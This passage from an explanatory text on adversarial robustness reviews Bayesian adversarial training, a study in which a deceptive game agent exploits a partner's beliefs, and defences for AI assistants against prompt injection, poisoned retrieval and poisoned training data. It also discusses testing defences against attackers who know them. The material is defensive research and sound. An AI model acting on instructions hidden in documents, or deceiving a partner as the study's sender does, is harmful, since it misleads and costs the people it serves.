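*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the idea to regression and to the full predicted distribution. One version uses the training examples as the possible originals. The user then has to keep the whole training set available and calculate the probability of each alteration, but for many step-by-step attacks that probability has no formula. The other version trains the model in advance on random attacks drawn from the model of the attacker, so predictions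 are as fast as usual. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one fixed attack and one best set of parameters, and smoothing is the case in which the "attacker" only adds noise.

They compared the methods on handwritten digits, using a 50-step attack:

| Defence | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
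| Training on randomised attacks of one kind | 96% | 67% |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Averaging over possible originals at the time of use | 89% | 81% |

Standard adversarial training looks weak here partly because it used only one-step attacks. The randomised version also used one-step attacks but did better, so uncertainty about the attack evidently helped. Averaging over originals gave the most protection, but it lowered accuracy on clean inputs by seven points because the average blurs the differences between digits.

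In a test on wine quality by Arce and colleagues, an attack raised the undefended model's typical error from 0.75 to 15.2. A model trained against a second network that had learned to produce attacks had an error of 0.79 on clean data and 0.90 under the same attack. The study used only small datasets, and its results are weak evidence about large language models.

### Noticing a partner who does not fit

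The methods above need some model of the attacker, but an agent may face a partner whose reasoning it cannot represent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that can detect this and change its behaviour without working out what the partner is doing.

The game has 12 rounds. In each, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes a sender either makes offers at random or bargains in a simple way. It refuses low offers from a bargainer to get better ones, but accepts everything from a random sender because refusing would not change later offers.

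A cleverer sender exploits this by opening with a generous offer that a bargainer would hardly ever make, so the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then offers very little. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal the trick, because a random sender is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other sequence of twelve. In the simulations, such senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

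The sequence is still atypical, like the flat grey image that a density model finds highly probable. Twelve random offers add up to 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Twelve offers of 0.1 add up to 1.2, more than four standard deviations below that. The agent therefore runs two checks against simulated partners of each type it knows:

- whether its total reward falls within the expected range
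- whether a file-compression program shrinks the sequence of offers by an unusual amount, which reveals too much repetition

If no known type passes, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs about the sender and refuses every further offer. This hurts the receiver too, but it gives a sender who can foresee it a reason to behave better. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

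False alarms are the main drawback. With strict settings, the agent mistook truly random senders for deceivers and refused money it could have had. Some settings cut the agent's reward by more than half against one of the deceptive senders, and no single setting was best against every partner.

Alon and colleagues also let the deceiver know exactly how the checks worked. The deceiver varied its offers and kept the total just inside the permitted range. It still deceived the agent but had to pay more to do so.

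### Separating data from instructions

A language model cannot reliably tell a command from a quotation, so some designs separate the two outside the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan to find the invoice, read the amount, and pay the account on file. Another model reads the invoice, but it cannot send messages or make payments, and it may return only a number. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. A command hidden in the invoice cannot add a step, because the plan was complete before any model read the invoice.

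This defence assumes that the user's request and the software are sound. It stops false instructions but not false facts, so an inflated amount would still go through unless the software compared it with the original order. It also rules out some useful requests, such as "do what Anna asks in her email", because the assistant may never take instructions from a document.

An assistant can guard against false facts by weighting claims according to their source. When it saves a claim, its software can save the origin too, so the assistant can still see that the claim came from a stranger's email when it later consults its notes. That would keep the office's belief in the new bank account at 2% instead of letting it rise to 50%. The software has to record the origin itself and ignore whatever source the text claims. The drawback, as with any slow learner, is that honest strangers also get little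 weight at first.

Voting can protect a model against planted web pages as well as poisoned training data. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method by Xiang and colleagues in which a model answers from each retrieved document separately and software then combines the answers. If an attacker wrote two of ten retrieved pages, the planted claim gets at most two votes, but an attacker who wrote six would win. The method is weakest on obscure subjects, where the planted page may be the only one, and it makes questions harder to answer when the evidence is spread over several documents.

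### Checking before a costly action

An independent check gives an attacker a separate obstacle. The office should phone the supplier on a number it already had. If it calls the number in the email, whoever sent the email will confirm the new account whether or not it is real, so the confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence.

A check is worth making when

probability of fraud × share of frauds the check catches × loss > cost of the check

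If a call to verify a $20,000 payment costs $5 of staff time and catches 95% of frauds, it pays for itself whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 0.026%, or about one in 3,800. For a $20 payment, the chance would have to exceed 26%. An assistant that asks for confirmation of everything will waste its user's time, and the user may start approving requests without reading them. A better rule is to check only actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

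Ghitu and Wicker suggest that an assistant proposing a bank transfer, for example, could mark each detail with the number of training examples an attacker would have had to poison to change it. A person could then check the details with low numbers by hand. This would warn the user about poisoned training data, but not about a false account number in an email.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

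Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of attacks designed before the defence existed. If a filter blocks 99% of such a collection, an attacker who can try 300 independent variations still has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Many published defences passed their original tests but failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

A fair test therefore gives the attacker the defence's design, its thresholds and enough attempts to exploit them. The attacker does not need the secret random numbers the system draws while running, because the defender can easily change those. If a spam filter removes exact copies, the tester should change a word in each copy. If an agent checks its total reward, the tester should keep that total just within what the agent accepts, as Alon and colleagues did.

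No attack within the stated budget can break a certified method's guarantee, so the tester should check the assumptions behind it instead. One way is to poison the shared pretrained model before the developer splits the fine-tuning data.

The attack also needs testing, because a faulty attack can make a weak defence look strong, as happened in the Bayesian network results that Feng and colleagues corrected. One simple check is to let the attacker change the input without limit. Accuracy should then collapse, since the attacker could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a 7. If accuracy stays high, the attack is broken and the result is not evidence that the defence works.
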